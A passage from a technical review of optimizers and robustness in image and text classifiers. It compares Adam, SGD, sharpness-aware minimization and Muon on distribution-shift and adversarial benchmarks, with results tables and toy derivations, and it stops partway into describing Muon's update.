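Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them with m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and ŝₜ = sₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ). The important step is the division by √ŝₜ, which is roughly the usual size of that weight's gradient. If one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another has 0.01, SGD moves the first 100 times as far as the second, but Adam moves both by about η. RMSProp, another adaptive optimizer, uses a similar division.

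The constant ε prevents division by zero and also controls how adaptive Adam is. With the common default of 10⁻⁸, the two weights in the example take equal steps. With ε = 1, the first weight's step is about 50 times the second's, and with ε = 100 it is 99 times as large, almost the same ratio as for SGD. Adam with a very large ε therefore behaves like momentum. With no limit on ε, a well-tuned Adam can always match momentum, so a comparison of the two has to limit ε.

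With no averaging and ε at zero, Adam moves every weight by exactly η in the direction that lowers the loss. Theorists often study this rule, called sign gradient descent, because it is much easier to analyse than Adam.

### Natural shifts

In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained over 20,000 models to compare three non-adaptive optimizers (SGD, momentum and Nesterov momentum) with two adaptive ones (RMSProp and Adam). They used the seven DomainBed datasets, two text datasets from WILDS, and the Backgrounds Challenge, which puts objects from ImageNet photographs on new backgrounds. Testing a second architecture on two of these datasets brought the total to 12 tasks. On most datasets, they used an automated search guided by in-distribution accuracy to try at least 200 settings per optimizer. They kept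 ε at or below 0.001 so that Adam would stay adaptive.

The two families reached similar in-distribution accuracy, but the best non-adaptive run had higher shifted accuracy than the best adaptive run on 10 of the 12 tasks. Comparing only SGD with momentum to Adam gives the same count, so the result doesn't come from testing three non-adaptive optimizers and only two adaptive ones. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The "best run" is the one with the highest shifted accuracy, and "top ten" is the average shifted accuracy of the ten runs with the highest in-distribution validation accuracy.

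| Dataset | What changes | Momentum, best run | Adam, best run | Momentum, top ten | Adam, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Worst demographic group | 57.69 | 46.82 | 50.09 | 33.13 |
| DomainNet | Style of image | 61.91 | 58.48 | 55.96 | 55.67 |
| Backgrounds Challenge | Background | 80.09 | 77.90 | 78.99 | 75.55 |
| Office-Home | Style of image | 65.01 | 63.82 | 62.65 | 60.09 |
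| TerraIncognita | Camera location | 62.41 | 61.35 | 44.67 | 41.82 |
| PACS | Style of image | 89.55 | 89.30 | 85.60 | 82.36 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of digits | 95.41 | 96.40 | 93.09 | 95.76 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 34.23 | 73.92 | 10.04 | 10.08 |

A count of wins doesn't show how much the margins vary. Momentum's best run beat Adam's by 10.87 points on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, but by only 0.25 points on PACS. The PACS margin is far too small to be meaningful by itself. When Naganuma and colleagues repeated one Adam configuration on PACS with three seeds, its shifted accuracy ranged from 81.20% to 87.06%. Momentum's ranged from 86.47% to 87.74%, and Adam was ahead with one of the three seeds.

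The best runs' scores also overstate how well both optimizers would do in practice, because Naganuma and colleagues used the shifted test data to pick those runs. A developer with no data from the new site couldn't do that. On TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs, momentum scored 62.41% when they picked the run this way but averaged 44.67% when they picked runs by validation accuracy. That gap of almost 18 points is much larger than any difference between the optimizers on the same dataset.

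Naganuma and colleagues also report that non-adaptive methods did better on 11 of 12 tasks at matched in-distribution accuracy. That count comes from the top-ten averages and includes Colored MNIST, where every optimizer scored about 10%. They separately average all the runs in the highest band of in-distribution accuracy, which matches accuracy more directly, and there the non-adaptive methods lead on 9 of 12 tasks. Since these models were about equally accurate on the original data, this is some evidence that non-adaptive optimizers improve effective robustness.

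Some of the large gap on CivilComments may come from Naganuma and colleagues' search rather than from Adam itself. The gap did persist under all eight learning-rate schedules they tried, with momentum ahead by 3 to 12 points. But Koh and colleagues reached 56.0% on the worst group with AdamW, a close variant of Adam, which is nine points better than the best of the 554 Adam runs in the search. Naganuma and colleagues checked their Adam results against published ones, but the figures they give for this check cover only DomainBed. They also searched the same range of learning rates for every optimizer, although Adam usually needs smaller ones than SGD.

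On the other text dataset, Amazon reviews, the result depended on the learning-rate schedule. Momentum beat Adam by 54.67% to 52.00% under the default schedule, but the two tied at 54.67% under a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve.

### Why Colored MNIST reverses the result

Colored MNIST is an artificial test of spurious correlation. The network must classify handwritten digits as below five or not, but 15% of the images are deliberately mislabelled, so a network that classifies every digit correctly by its shape scores only 85%. Each digit is also coloured red or green, and in the training data colour predicts the label better than shape does. The link between colour and label is reversed in the test data, where a network that relies on colour is right about 10% of the time.

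Networks trained with non-adaptive optimizers learned the colour rule and did worse than guessing on the test data. Networks trained with Adam went on to memorise the training images, and their training accuracy rose towards 100% while their validation accuracy stayed flat. This overfitting, which is normally harmful, helped here because a network that memorises individual images depends less on colour.

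This is a poor reason to prefer Adam. The best adaptive run, which used RMSProp, scored 89.30%, higher than a classifier could score by reading every digit correctly. It must have used colour in the opposite way from the training data, and nobody could have known to choose it without seeing the test data. The advantage disappears in the top-ten averages, and with a different architecture, a 20-layer ResNet, the best momentum run scored slightly higher than the best adaptive run (33.50% versus 31.47%).

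### How much extra benchmark accuracy is worth

Naganuma and colleagues also plotted shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy for all their runs and found three patterns. On DomainNet, shifted accuracy rose steadily with in-distribution accuracy (linear returns). On PACS and most of the other DomainBed datasets, the last few points of in-distribution accuracy brought the largest gains in shifted accuracy (increasing returns). On CivilComments, shifted accuracy leveled off while in-distribution accuracy continued to rise (diminishing returns).

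Some of the curves stayed bent on the probit scale, so they are real exceptions to the straight line that Miller and colleagues describe. The shape of the curve also affects how much tuning helps. A developer who stops tuning an optimizer early could lose a good deal of accuracy under distribution shift on data like PACS, while further tuning for the benchmark would achieve little on data like CivilComments, where the choice of optimizer could matter more.

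### Noise and adversarial attacks

The case for SGD looks stronger when the shift is a small change to each input. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained networks with SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven image datasets. They tried a wide range of learning rates, picked the model with the best validation accuracy, and averaged the results of three runs. Accuracy on clean images was similar for all three optimizers. They then tested the networks on images with random noise and on images altered by two kinds of adversarial attack. The figures below are averages over these three tests.

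| Dataset | SGD (%) | Adam (%) | RMSProp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 77.97 | 65.64 | 63.54 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 77.95 | 67.60 | 71.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.21 | 57.71 | 56.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.65 | 45.25 | 47.55 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 69.08 | 65.60 | 65.37 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 71.42 | 55.03 | 53.16 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 67.59 | 58.86 | 57.98 |

SGD outperformed Adam on every dataset, by 3.5 to 16.4 points, and results were consistent for vision transformers and an audio dataset. Large margins that all favor SGD are better evidence than a small lead on PACS.

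Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to parts of an image that are unnecessary for classifying it. An image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine checkerboards (high frequencies). The researchers removed more than half of these patterns from the training images, either the faintest or the finest, and the networks still did well on the original test images, so the missing patterns were irrelevant to the task. Ordinary training doesn't penalise weights that respond to irrelevant patterns, because those patterns are almost absent from the training data. But if noise or an attacker adds the patterns later, those weights start to affect the network's output.

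An example with three-pixel images shows how Adam can produce such weights. If none of the training images contains the pattern (1, −2, 1), a linear model's gradient won't contain it either. The gradient might be (3, 1, −1), and multiplying it by the pattern pixel by pixel and adding the results gives 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. An SGD step along this gradient therefore leaves the model's response to the pattern unchanged. Sign gradient descent keeps only the signs, (1, 1, −1), and the same calculation gives 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so its step changes the model's response to a pattern that was absent from the training images.

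Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. If a model with weights w fits the data perfectly, the loss from the worst possible change of size ε to its input (here ε is the size of the attack, not Adam's constant) is

(ε²/2) × ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Every unneeded weight therefore makes the model more fragile. In their three-dimensional example, gradient descent left the irrelevant weight at its small starting value, while sign gradient descent pushed it away from zero and could not correct it afterwards. The second model's loss under attack was about 15% higher.

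They also checked the explanation on real networks. They divided the frequencies into ten bands and added the same amount of noise to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the networks about equally. As the noise moved to higher bands, the networks trained with SGD soon became insensitive to it, but those trained with Adam and RMSProp often did not. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were highly vulnerable to noise in the middle and upper bands.

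Their last piece of evidence is weaker. For a deep network they replace ‖w‖ with an upper bound on how far a small change in the input can move the output. This bound was lower for SGD on all seven datasets, but the gap between the two optimizers' bounds doesn't track the size of SGD's advantage. On CIFAR-100 the bounds differed by about 4% and accuracy by 10.4 points, while on SVHN the bounds differed by 34% and accuracy by only 3.5 points.

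### Weaker evidence on attacks and corruption

Khoury (2020) suggested in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* that adaptive optimizers give irrelevant features too much influence. In his theoretical example, a linear classifier is trained on examples that each have one feature equal to the label, two that always equal 1, and some private features that no other example shares. Positive examples have one private feature and negative examples have five. The private features are useless for classifying new examples, but an adaptive optimizer gives each of them as much weight as the feature that equals the label.

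An attacker can then combine many small changes. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative training examples, it is enough to change every feature by slightly more than

3 / (3 + n₊ + 5n₋)

to overturn a correct answer. This is 0.048 with ten examples of each class and 0.005 with a hundred. For the classifier that SGD finds, the required change approaches 0.25 as the number of examples grows. The example doesn't isolate robustness, however, because the adaptive classifier also labels every new example positive. It is inaccurate as well as fragile, while the networks that Ma and colleagues compared were about equally accurate.

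Khoury's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave mixed results for ordinary training, although he concludes from them that non-adaptive methods consistently produce more robust models. He used two kinds of attack on each dataset and scored each network by its average accuracy over a range of attack strengths, where 1 is perfect. Non-adaptive optimizers came first in two of the four tests and adaptive ones in the other two. On MNIST, for example, the adaptive optimizer RMSProp scored 0.33 against the attack that limits the change to each pixel, and momentum, which is non-adaptive, scored 0.26. Each test included only one final model per optimizer, so chance could explain many of these differences.

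After adversarial training, the ranking of optimizers was more consistent and most of the gaps were smaller. SGD or momentum came first or tied for first in all four tests, usually leading Adam by 0.01 to 0.03. Larger gaps remained at some attack strengths. For example, on CIFAR-10 at a standard strength, the momentum model was 45% accurate and the RMSProp model was 34% accurate.

Common corruptions such as blur and fog may depend less on the optimizer. Naganuma and colleagues tested small networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies such corruptions to CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy averaged 42.89% with momentum and 42.06% with Adam, but both figures had a standard deviation of more than 6 points, so the gap is not evidence of a difference. The large gaps Ma and colleagues found were for random noise and adversarial attacks, and they may not hold for a chest X-ray blurred by movement.

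### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector can use a classifier's outputs to flag inputs that belong to none of its classes, for example by treating low confidence as a warning. In *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay (2020) examined whether the choice of optimizer affects such detectors. They trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with seven optimizers and tested seven detectors on images from other datasets and on pure noise.

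The networks for each dataset had similar accuracy, but their ability to detect unfamiliar images varied. One test showed clothing images to networks trained on digits. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of real digits, the detector wrongly accepted an average of 7.2% of the clothing images over five runs with SGD and 11.4% over five runs with Adam. But Adam's runs ranged from 7.5% to 16.5%, so comparing a single run of each could have favored either optimizer.

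These results don't favour non-adaptive optimizers as a group. Abdelzad and colleagues list the top two optimizers for each detector on each dataset, using a score that rewards both good and consistent detection. Nadam, which adds Nesterov momentum to Adam, appears in 9 of the 14 lists. SGD and RMSProp appear in 6 each, and Adam in none. The best optimizer also depended on the detector. The study used each optimizer's default settings and only two simple datasets, so the ranking is unlikely to apply to a hospital's classifier. But it shows that a detector can work better on one network than on another with the same benchmark accuracy, so developers should test the detector again if they change the optimizer.

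### Simplicity bias and the case for Adam

The evidence for Adam starts from simplicity bias, a known weakness of SGD. Networks trained with SGD tend to learn simple solutions, such as a straight boundary between classes or a rule that uses only the easiest feature. This can help on ordinary test data, but it does harm when the easiest feature is spurious, such as the chest drain.

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that Adam's scaling can counter this bias in a small case. Their data have two useful features. Negative examples form one cluster, and positive examples form two. Both positive clusters lie further along the first feature, with one above and one below the negative cluster on the second. The first feature alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary also uses the second, so it bends.

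The analysis assumes a two-layer network with a simplified loss and unlimited data. Under gradient descent, every neuron ends up responding only to the first feature, so the decision boundary is straight. Under sign gradient descent, the neurons that raise the positive class's score end up responding equally to both features, and the boundary bends.

This happens because sign gradient descent changes the direction of the update, as in the three-pixel example. If a neuron's gradient is 1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second, gradient descent moves the neuron almost entirely towards the first, while sign gradient descent moves it equally towards both. The second feature is informative here, so the extra weight on it is useful.

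Vasudeva and colleagues illustrate one setting in which the positive clusters are centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), the negative cluster is at (−0.375, 0), and the spread is 0.1. A straight boundary at zero on the first feature misclassifies about 0.6% of new examples, and the bent boundary in their theorem misclassifies about 0.07%, so both would score very well on a benchmark.

The gap in performance between the two boundaries can be much larger under a shift. If the first feature falls by 0.2 for every example, the straight boundary misses about 40% of the positives and the bent one about 12%. If the first feature rises by 0.2 instead, the straight boundary does slightly better, with false alarms on about 4% of the negatives, compared with 7% for the bent one. Even in this simple case, which optimizer is more robust depends on the direction of the shift.

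Vasudeva and colleagues also found that Adam had better accuracy than SGD on the worst group in four real benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA (photographs of faces), MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) and CivilComments. Adam also did better on images that join an easy digit to a harder photograph, where the digit is the spurious feature. They don't argue that Adam is always preferable, and they note that simplicity bias can be beneficial.

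### Why rotating the data can remove Adam's advantage

Adam scales each weight's update separately, so its behaviour depends on which axes describe the data. Gradient descent doesn't depend on the axes, so rotating all the data and the starting weights together rotates the solution it finds in the same way.

Suppose the two features in Vasudeva and colleagues' example are rotated by 45 degrees, so that each input now mixes them. The examples are no easier or harder to classify, but the gradient (1, 0.1) becomes about (0.64, 0.78). Its signs are (1, 1), which is the direction in which the first feature now lies. Sign gradient descent therefore moves the neuron towards the first feature alone, as gradient descent nearly does, and no longer puts extra weight on the second.

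An October 2025 paper found that Adam's advantage depends on the geometry of the data and can vanish under rotation. This limits how far the theorem applies to images. An X-ray classifier takes pixels as input, and neither a chest drain nor the edge of a collapsed lung lies along a single pixel's axis. Later layers of the network may represent them along separate axes, but nothing guarantees this. Adam's better results on Waterbirds and similar datasets are therefore evidence about those datasets, and the theorem explains them only if the useful features line up with the weights in a similar way.

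### How the results fit together

Adam's scaling increases the influence of features that have small gradients, which can help or harm robustness. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, these features are fine patterns unrelated to the class, so the extra weight makes the network more vulnerable to noise and attacks. In Vasudeva and colleagues' example, the small-gradient feature is informative, and a network that uses it depends less on another feature that a shift might make unreliable. Adam could have both effects on a chest X-ray classifier, making it less dependent on the chest drain but more sensitive to scanner noise. None of these comparisons used medical images, so it is unknown which effect would be larger at a second hospital.

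Architecture can shrink or reverse the difference. Averaging several good runs on PACS, Naganuma and colleagues found that SGD with momentum scored about 3 points higher than Adam with a ResNet-50, but 0.2 points higher with a vision transformer. The ResNet-50 gap almost disappeared when they replaced the ordinary training objective with either of two that encourage a network to behave consistently across data sources.

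Naganuma and colleagues and Vasudeva and colleagues both measured worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, but they reached opposite conclusions about which type of optimizer does better. This is the one direct contradiction, and differences in tuning are the most likely reason for it. Both studies tested the same shift, so the type of shift can't explain the disagreement. The AdamW baseline suggests that the Adam runs in the larger study could have performed better. To settle the matter, someone would have to train the same network with both optimizers, give each a suitable range of learning rates, and repeat the best settings with several seeds.

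## Does sharpness-aware minimization improve robustness as well as accuracy?

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) usually raises benchmark accuracy. It also makes classifiers of small images harder to attack, though far less so than adversarial training does. Its effect on robustness to natural distribution shifts is mixed. SAM is based on the idea that a network whose loss stays low when its weights change slightly should also cope better with new data. Developers can combine it with SGD or Adam because it changes only the point at which the optimizer computes the gradient.

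### Sharpness and the SAM update

Training ends at some set of weights w where the loss L(w) on the training data is low. The sharpness at w is the largest rise in loss that a small change to the weights can cause:

sharpness(w) = max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all changes ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here ‖ε‖ is the length of the change and ρ is a radius that the developer chooses. A minimum with low sharpness is called flat. Suppose a network had a single weight w and a loss of ½aw². With ρ = 0.1, the sharpness at the minimum would be 0.5 for a = 100 and 0.005 for a = 1. The training loss is zero at both minima, so the ordinary training objective does not distinguish between them.

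Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed minimising the worst loss in the neighbourhood instead of the loss at w itself. With a standard penalty on large weights, the objective is

min over w of [ max L(w + ε) + λ‖w‖² ], with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the exact worst point at every step would take too long, so SAM approximates it. It first computes the gradient g at the current weights and moves a distance ρ uphill:

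ε̂ = ρg / ‖g‖

It then computes the gradient again at this higher point, goes back to w and takes an ordinary step with the new gradient:

w ← w − η∇L(w + ε̂)

In the one-weight example, the learning rate is 0.01 and the weight starts at 0.02. When a = 100, SGD lands exactly on the minimum. SAM measures the gradient at 0.12, overshoots to −0.10, and jumps between −0.10 and 0.10 without settling. When a = 1, SAM comes within 0.001 of the minimum and stays there. SAM therefore tends to leave sharp minima and remain in flat ones. Each SAM step computes two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

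### From changed weights to changed inputs

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) give a simple argument that a network that tolerates changed weights might also tolerate changed images. Suppose one layer turns its input x into Wx. Changing the weights by D gives Wx + Dx, and changing the input by d gives Wx + Wd. In both cases the later layers receive a slightly disturbed version of Wx, so a network that tolerates one disturbance may tolerate the other.

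This argument covers only small changes, and a film from a new scanner may differ greatly from every training film. SAM also measures the loss only on training images. A network that relies on the chest drain can have a low loss at w and everywhere around it, and therefore a flat minimum, but still miss untreated patients.

Sharpness can also change without affecting the classifier's behaviour. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the sharpness but leaves every answer the same. Adaptive sharpness corrects for this by letting each weight change in proportion to its size.

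Theory gives limited support. Foret and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss on new data from the same source is at most the worst loss in the neighbourhood plus a term that depends on the size of the weights. That result doesn't cover distribution shift. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) extends it to new sources by adding a term for the distance between the training data and the new data. The added term is the same for every network. If the two sets of data don't overlap at all, it equals the largest possible loss, so the bound holds for any classifier.

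Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, connect sharpness to shifted error more directly. They divide all possible examples into K cells and show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

shifted loss ≤ training loss + Md + 2v + 3M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n)

M is the largest possible loss and n is the number of training examples. The distance d is large when the new data fall into different cells from the training data, and v is the most the loss can vary within a cell. A second theorem shows that low sharpness keeps v small. Low sharpness therefore helps when the shift moves examples within their cells, but not when it moves them to other cells.

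The second theorem needs strong assumptions. The network must have one hidden layer with random, untrained weights, unlike a deep X-ray classifier. The curvature of the loss must change gradually within each cell, and the training example with the highest loss in a cell must lie near a point where the loss is lowest. The bound is also very loose. With the 500 examples and 1,000 cells that Zou and colleagues use in a synthetic experiment, the last term alone is about five times the largest possible loss at 95% confidence. Even a tight upper bound wouldn't guarantee that the flatter of two networks makes fewer errors.

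### Accuracy on familiar and new sources

SAM's gains on ordinary test sets are well supported. Foret and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with and without SAM, five times each. They let SGD train for twice as many passes to offset SAM's extra computation, and reported SGD's better result. On a wide ResNet, the most widely used of these networks, SAM had the lower error in every setting they list. With the strongest data augmentation and long training, SAM reduced the network's error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100.

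Foret and colleagues also found that SAM handles wrong training labels about as well as methods designed for that purpose. This could matter under distribution shift, since Sanyal and colleagues found that networks that fit wrong labels can lose accuracy on shifted data. However, Foret and colleagues tested SAM only on data like the training data.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) tested SAM on new sources in *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts*. They used five DomainBed datasets, held out each source in turn, and averaged three runs. The table gives their accuracies in percent. The last column gives Cha and colleagues' results for SWAD, a different way of finding flat minima.

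| Dataset | In-distribution, ordinary training | In-distribution, SAM | Shifted, ordinary training | Shifted, SAM | Shifted, SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.6 | 97.3 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 84.6 | 84.8 | 77.3 | 79.4 | 79.1 |
| Office-Home | 84.2 | 85.8 | 66.5 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 93.6 | 88.9 | 46.1 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| DomainNet | 67.1 | 68.5 | 43.8 | 44.3 | 46.5 |
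| Average | 85.2 | 85.1 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

SAM raised average shifted accuracy by only 0.6 points, but its effect varied widely between datasets. On VLCS and Office-Home, shifted accuracy rose by more than in-distribution accuracy. This may be a gain in effective robustness, but confirming it would require a trend line for these datasets. On TerraIncognita, SAM lost 4.7 points in distribution and 2.8 points at new camera locations. It did worse there than ordinary training at every radius that Zhang, Fan and colleagues tried.

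They attribute the failure to how SAM chooses its uphill step. When training data come from several sources, the network learns some faster than others. The sources it has learned least have the largest gradients, so they dominate the direction of the step, and SAM mostly measures sharpness for them. In support of this explanation, reducing the influence of sources with above-average loss raised shifted accuracy to 47.9% on TerraIncognita and to 66.4% on average across the five datasets.

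Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization* that when a few training images are badly corrupted, the more common clean images can determine the measured sharpness, so SAM does little for the corrupted ones. A hospital's training set has the same imbalance if most films are clear and a few are badly blurred.

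SWAD averages the weights that an unmodified optimizer produces. An earlier method, stochastic weight averaging, saves the weights every few passes through the data and usually averages fewer than ten copies. SWAD instead averages the weights from every step, starting when the validation loss first stops falling and ending when it has clearly begun to rise, so that the average leaves out weights from an overfitted network.

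Cha and colleagues report that SWAD raised average accuracy on shifted data by 3.6 points. That comparison uses a figure of 40.9% for ordinary training on DomainNet, though, and the average gain is 3.0 points against the stronger baseline in the table. The improvement is still substantial and appears on all five datasets.

It is less clear whether flatness is the cause. On PACS, SWAD found flatter minima than ordinary training, SAM and the earlier averaging method. Cha and colleagues point out that Mixup and CutMix, which blend training images and often raise ordinary test accuracy, did not help on new sources. SWAD's gain is therefore unlikely to be a simple by-product of better in-distribution accuracy. But averaging also smooths out the random effects of individual training steps, which might help even if flatness had no effect.

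### Adversarial attacks

Wei and colleagues trained the same small ResNet separately with SGD, SAM and adversarial training, then attacked each network the same way. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 or 2/255 of its full range. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over three runs. The SAM results are for the largest radius they tried.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 1/255 | CIFAR-100, 2/255 |
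|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 | 76.9 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| SAM | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 | 78.7 | 28.3 | 6.5 |
| Adversarial training, limit 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 60.4 | 46.6 |
| Adversarial training, limit 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 60.4 | 55.1 | 50.4 |

On CIFAR-10, SAM raised accuracy under the weaker attack by 16.5 points without reducing clean accuracy. The milder form of adversarial training raised accuracy under the same attack by 46.8 points but reduced clean accuracy by 0.9 points. When the attack was twice as strong, SAM raised accuracy by only 6.7 points, and adversarial training raised it by 66.6. The network trained with SAM classified only 15.6% of images correctly under this barely visible change, so it is not safe against an attacker.

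Wei and colleagues suggest SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when a developer can't accept lower clean accuracy or much more computation. The argument about computation is sound, because their adversarial training took about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. The argument about clean accuracy is weaker on CIFAR-10. One version of adversarial training, which limited the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, had a clean accuracy of 94.5%, almost the same as SGD, and classified 82.2% of images correctly under the weaker attack. On CIFAR-100, the same version lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points.

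Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, a follow-up with more datasets and stronger attacks. The figures below for accuracy under attack were measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, attacked |
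|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 11.4 | 57.4 | 2.5 |
| SAM | 94.7 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 25.4 | 57.9 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial training | 89.2 | 84.8 | 64.2 | 57.5 | 41.6 | 32.8 |

Their introduction highlights a larger gain on CIFAR-100, from 3.4% with Adam to 25.4% with SAM. SGD alone reached 11.4%, so 8 of those 22 points come from comparing SAM with the weaker optimizer. The gain also depended on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, SAM improved accuracy under attack by 11.9 points over SGD in the small ResNet, but by 2.4 in a wider ResNet and 2.9 in a vision transformer.

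Both papers use a toy model to explain why SAM helps less than adversarial training. In the model, one feature is reliable and hard to alter, and many weak features have an average size of η. Adversarial training with limit ε multiplies the relative weight on the reliable feature by η / (η − ε), while SAM with radius ε multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε². If η is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, adversarial training doubles that weight and SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. The comparison is rough because ε limits changes to weights in SAM and changes to inputs in adversarial training, but it shows how much weaker SAM's indirect effect can be.

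SAM's advantage under attack did not extend to ordinary image corruption. Zhang, He and colleagues tested nine kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10 images. SAM scored 32.6% and SGD 34.9%, even though SAM was more accurate on clean images. Two variants of SAM did slightly better than SGD, at 36.3% and 36.7%. The test used a sample of 1,000 images, so these differences of about two points are weak evidence. Two versions of adversarial training did much worse, at 15.7% and 23.1%.

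### Does a flatter minimum predict fewer errors?

SAM could improve a classifier for reasons unrelated to flatness, so these results don't establish that flatness itself is a sign of robustness. If it were, developers could estimate how well a classifier would do on data from other sources by measuring its sharpness on their own training data. Zou and colleagues found some support for this link, though they measured sharpness only in the last layer. They compared networks that had ordinary training but different seeds and settings, with 18 trained on Camelyon17 and 60 for each held-out source in PACS. The flatter networks tended to do better on the held-out source.

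A broader study, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023), found no such pattern. It measured adaptive sharpness in 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Their error rates ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, which left plenty of variation for a useful measure to explain. Either sharpness was unrelated to error, or flatter networks tended to make more mistakes. The same was true on three shifted test sets: artistic renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A.

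The results were similar for 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text. Other researchers had fine-tuned most of these versions on ImageNet with varied settings. The flatter versions consistently did worse on the shifted test sets. The learning rate is a likely reason. A high learning rate tends to produce flat minima, but during fine-tuning it also destroys features that CLIP learned from a much larger dataset and that help it on unfamiliar images. A developer who chose the flattest version would often get one that had lost these features.

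These networks may have been too large, or too far from zero training error, for sharpness to work as intended. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 small ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, some with SAM, and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter minima had lower test error. But across all the ResNets, the rank correlation between sharpness and error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the researchers rescaled the network's outputs before measuring sharpness. The relation was even less clear on corrupted images.

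Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, found a similar limit when they compared optimizers. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, with 64 runs each for SGD, Adam and two versions of Muon, a newer optimizer that updates each layer's weights as a matrix. They compared sharpness with the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus validation accuracy on images from the same source.

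With a fixed learning rate, adaptive sharpness correlated with the generalization gap within each optimizer (0.45 to 0.69), but it did not explain the differences between optimizers. One version of Muon had less than half of Adam's sharpness but a larger gap, 7 points compared with 4. When the learning rate decreased during training, as in most practical procedures, the correlation within each optimizer disappeared, and Muon had both the sharpest minima and the highest validation accuracy. The study included no shifted data, but sharpness is unlikely to be useful for comparing optimizers on such data if it fails on familiar images.

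### Can flatness stand in for a test on shifted data?

Sharpness can't show whether a classifier will be accurate at a new hospital. It is computed from the training data, so it stays the same wherever the classifier is used, while accuracy may be good at one hospital and poor at another. Sharpness is especially unhelpful for judging SAM, which is designed to reduce it. A low value shows that the optimizer worked as designed, but not whether the classifier classifies unfamiliar films any better.

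Sharpness is risky to rely on even when choosing among several runs of one training procedure, where the correlations have been strongest. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 50 copies of BERT, a language model, that differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test data, but on one kind of shifted example, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across the full set of 100 copies. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04. Testing each copy on a modest number of labelled examples from the shifted data would have identified the ones that failed, which sharpness could not do.

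## Does the Muon optimizer improve robustness as well as accuracy?

Muon did well on familiar images in Čović and colleagues' comparison. On corrupted images, networks trained with Muon have done better than networks trained with Adam or SGD, though the lead over SGD was tiny on one of two architectures. It is unclear how much of this lead comes from higher accuracy in general. In adversarial training, Muon roughly matches SGD on convolutional networks but falls behind it on most transformer runs and on ImageNet.

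### How Muon updates a layer

The weights of a layer form a matrix W with one row per neuron and one column per input. SGD and Adam treat this matrix as a list of separate numbers, while Muon uses its structure. Muon first averages recent gradients into a momentum matrix, where Gₜ is the gradient for the current batch:

Mₜ = βMₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)Gₜ

A singular value decomposition then splits this matrix into separate patterns:

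Mₜ = UΣVᵀ

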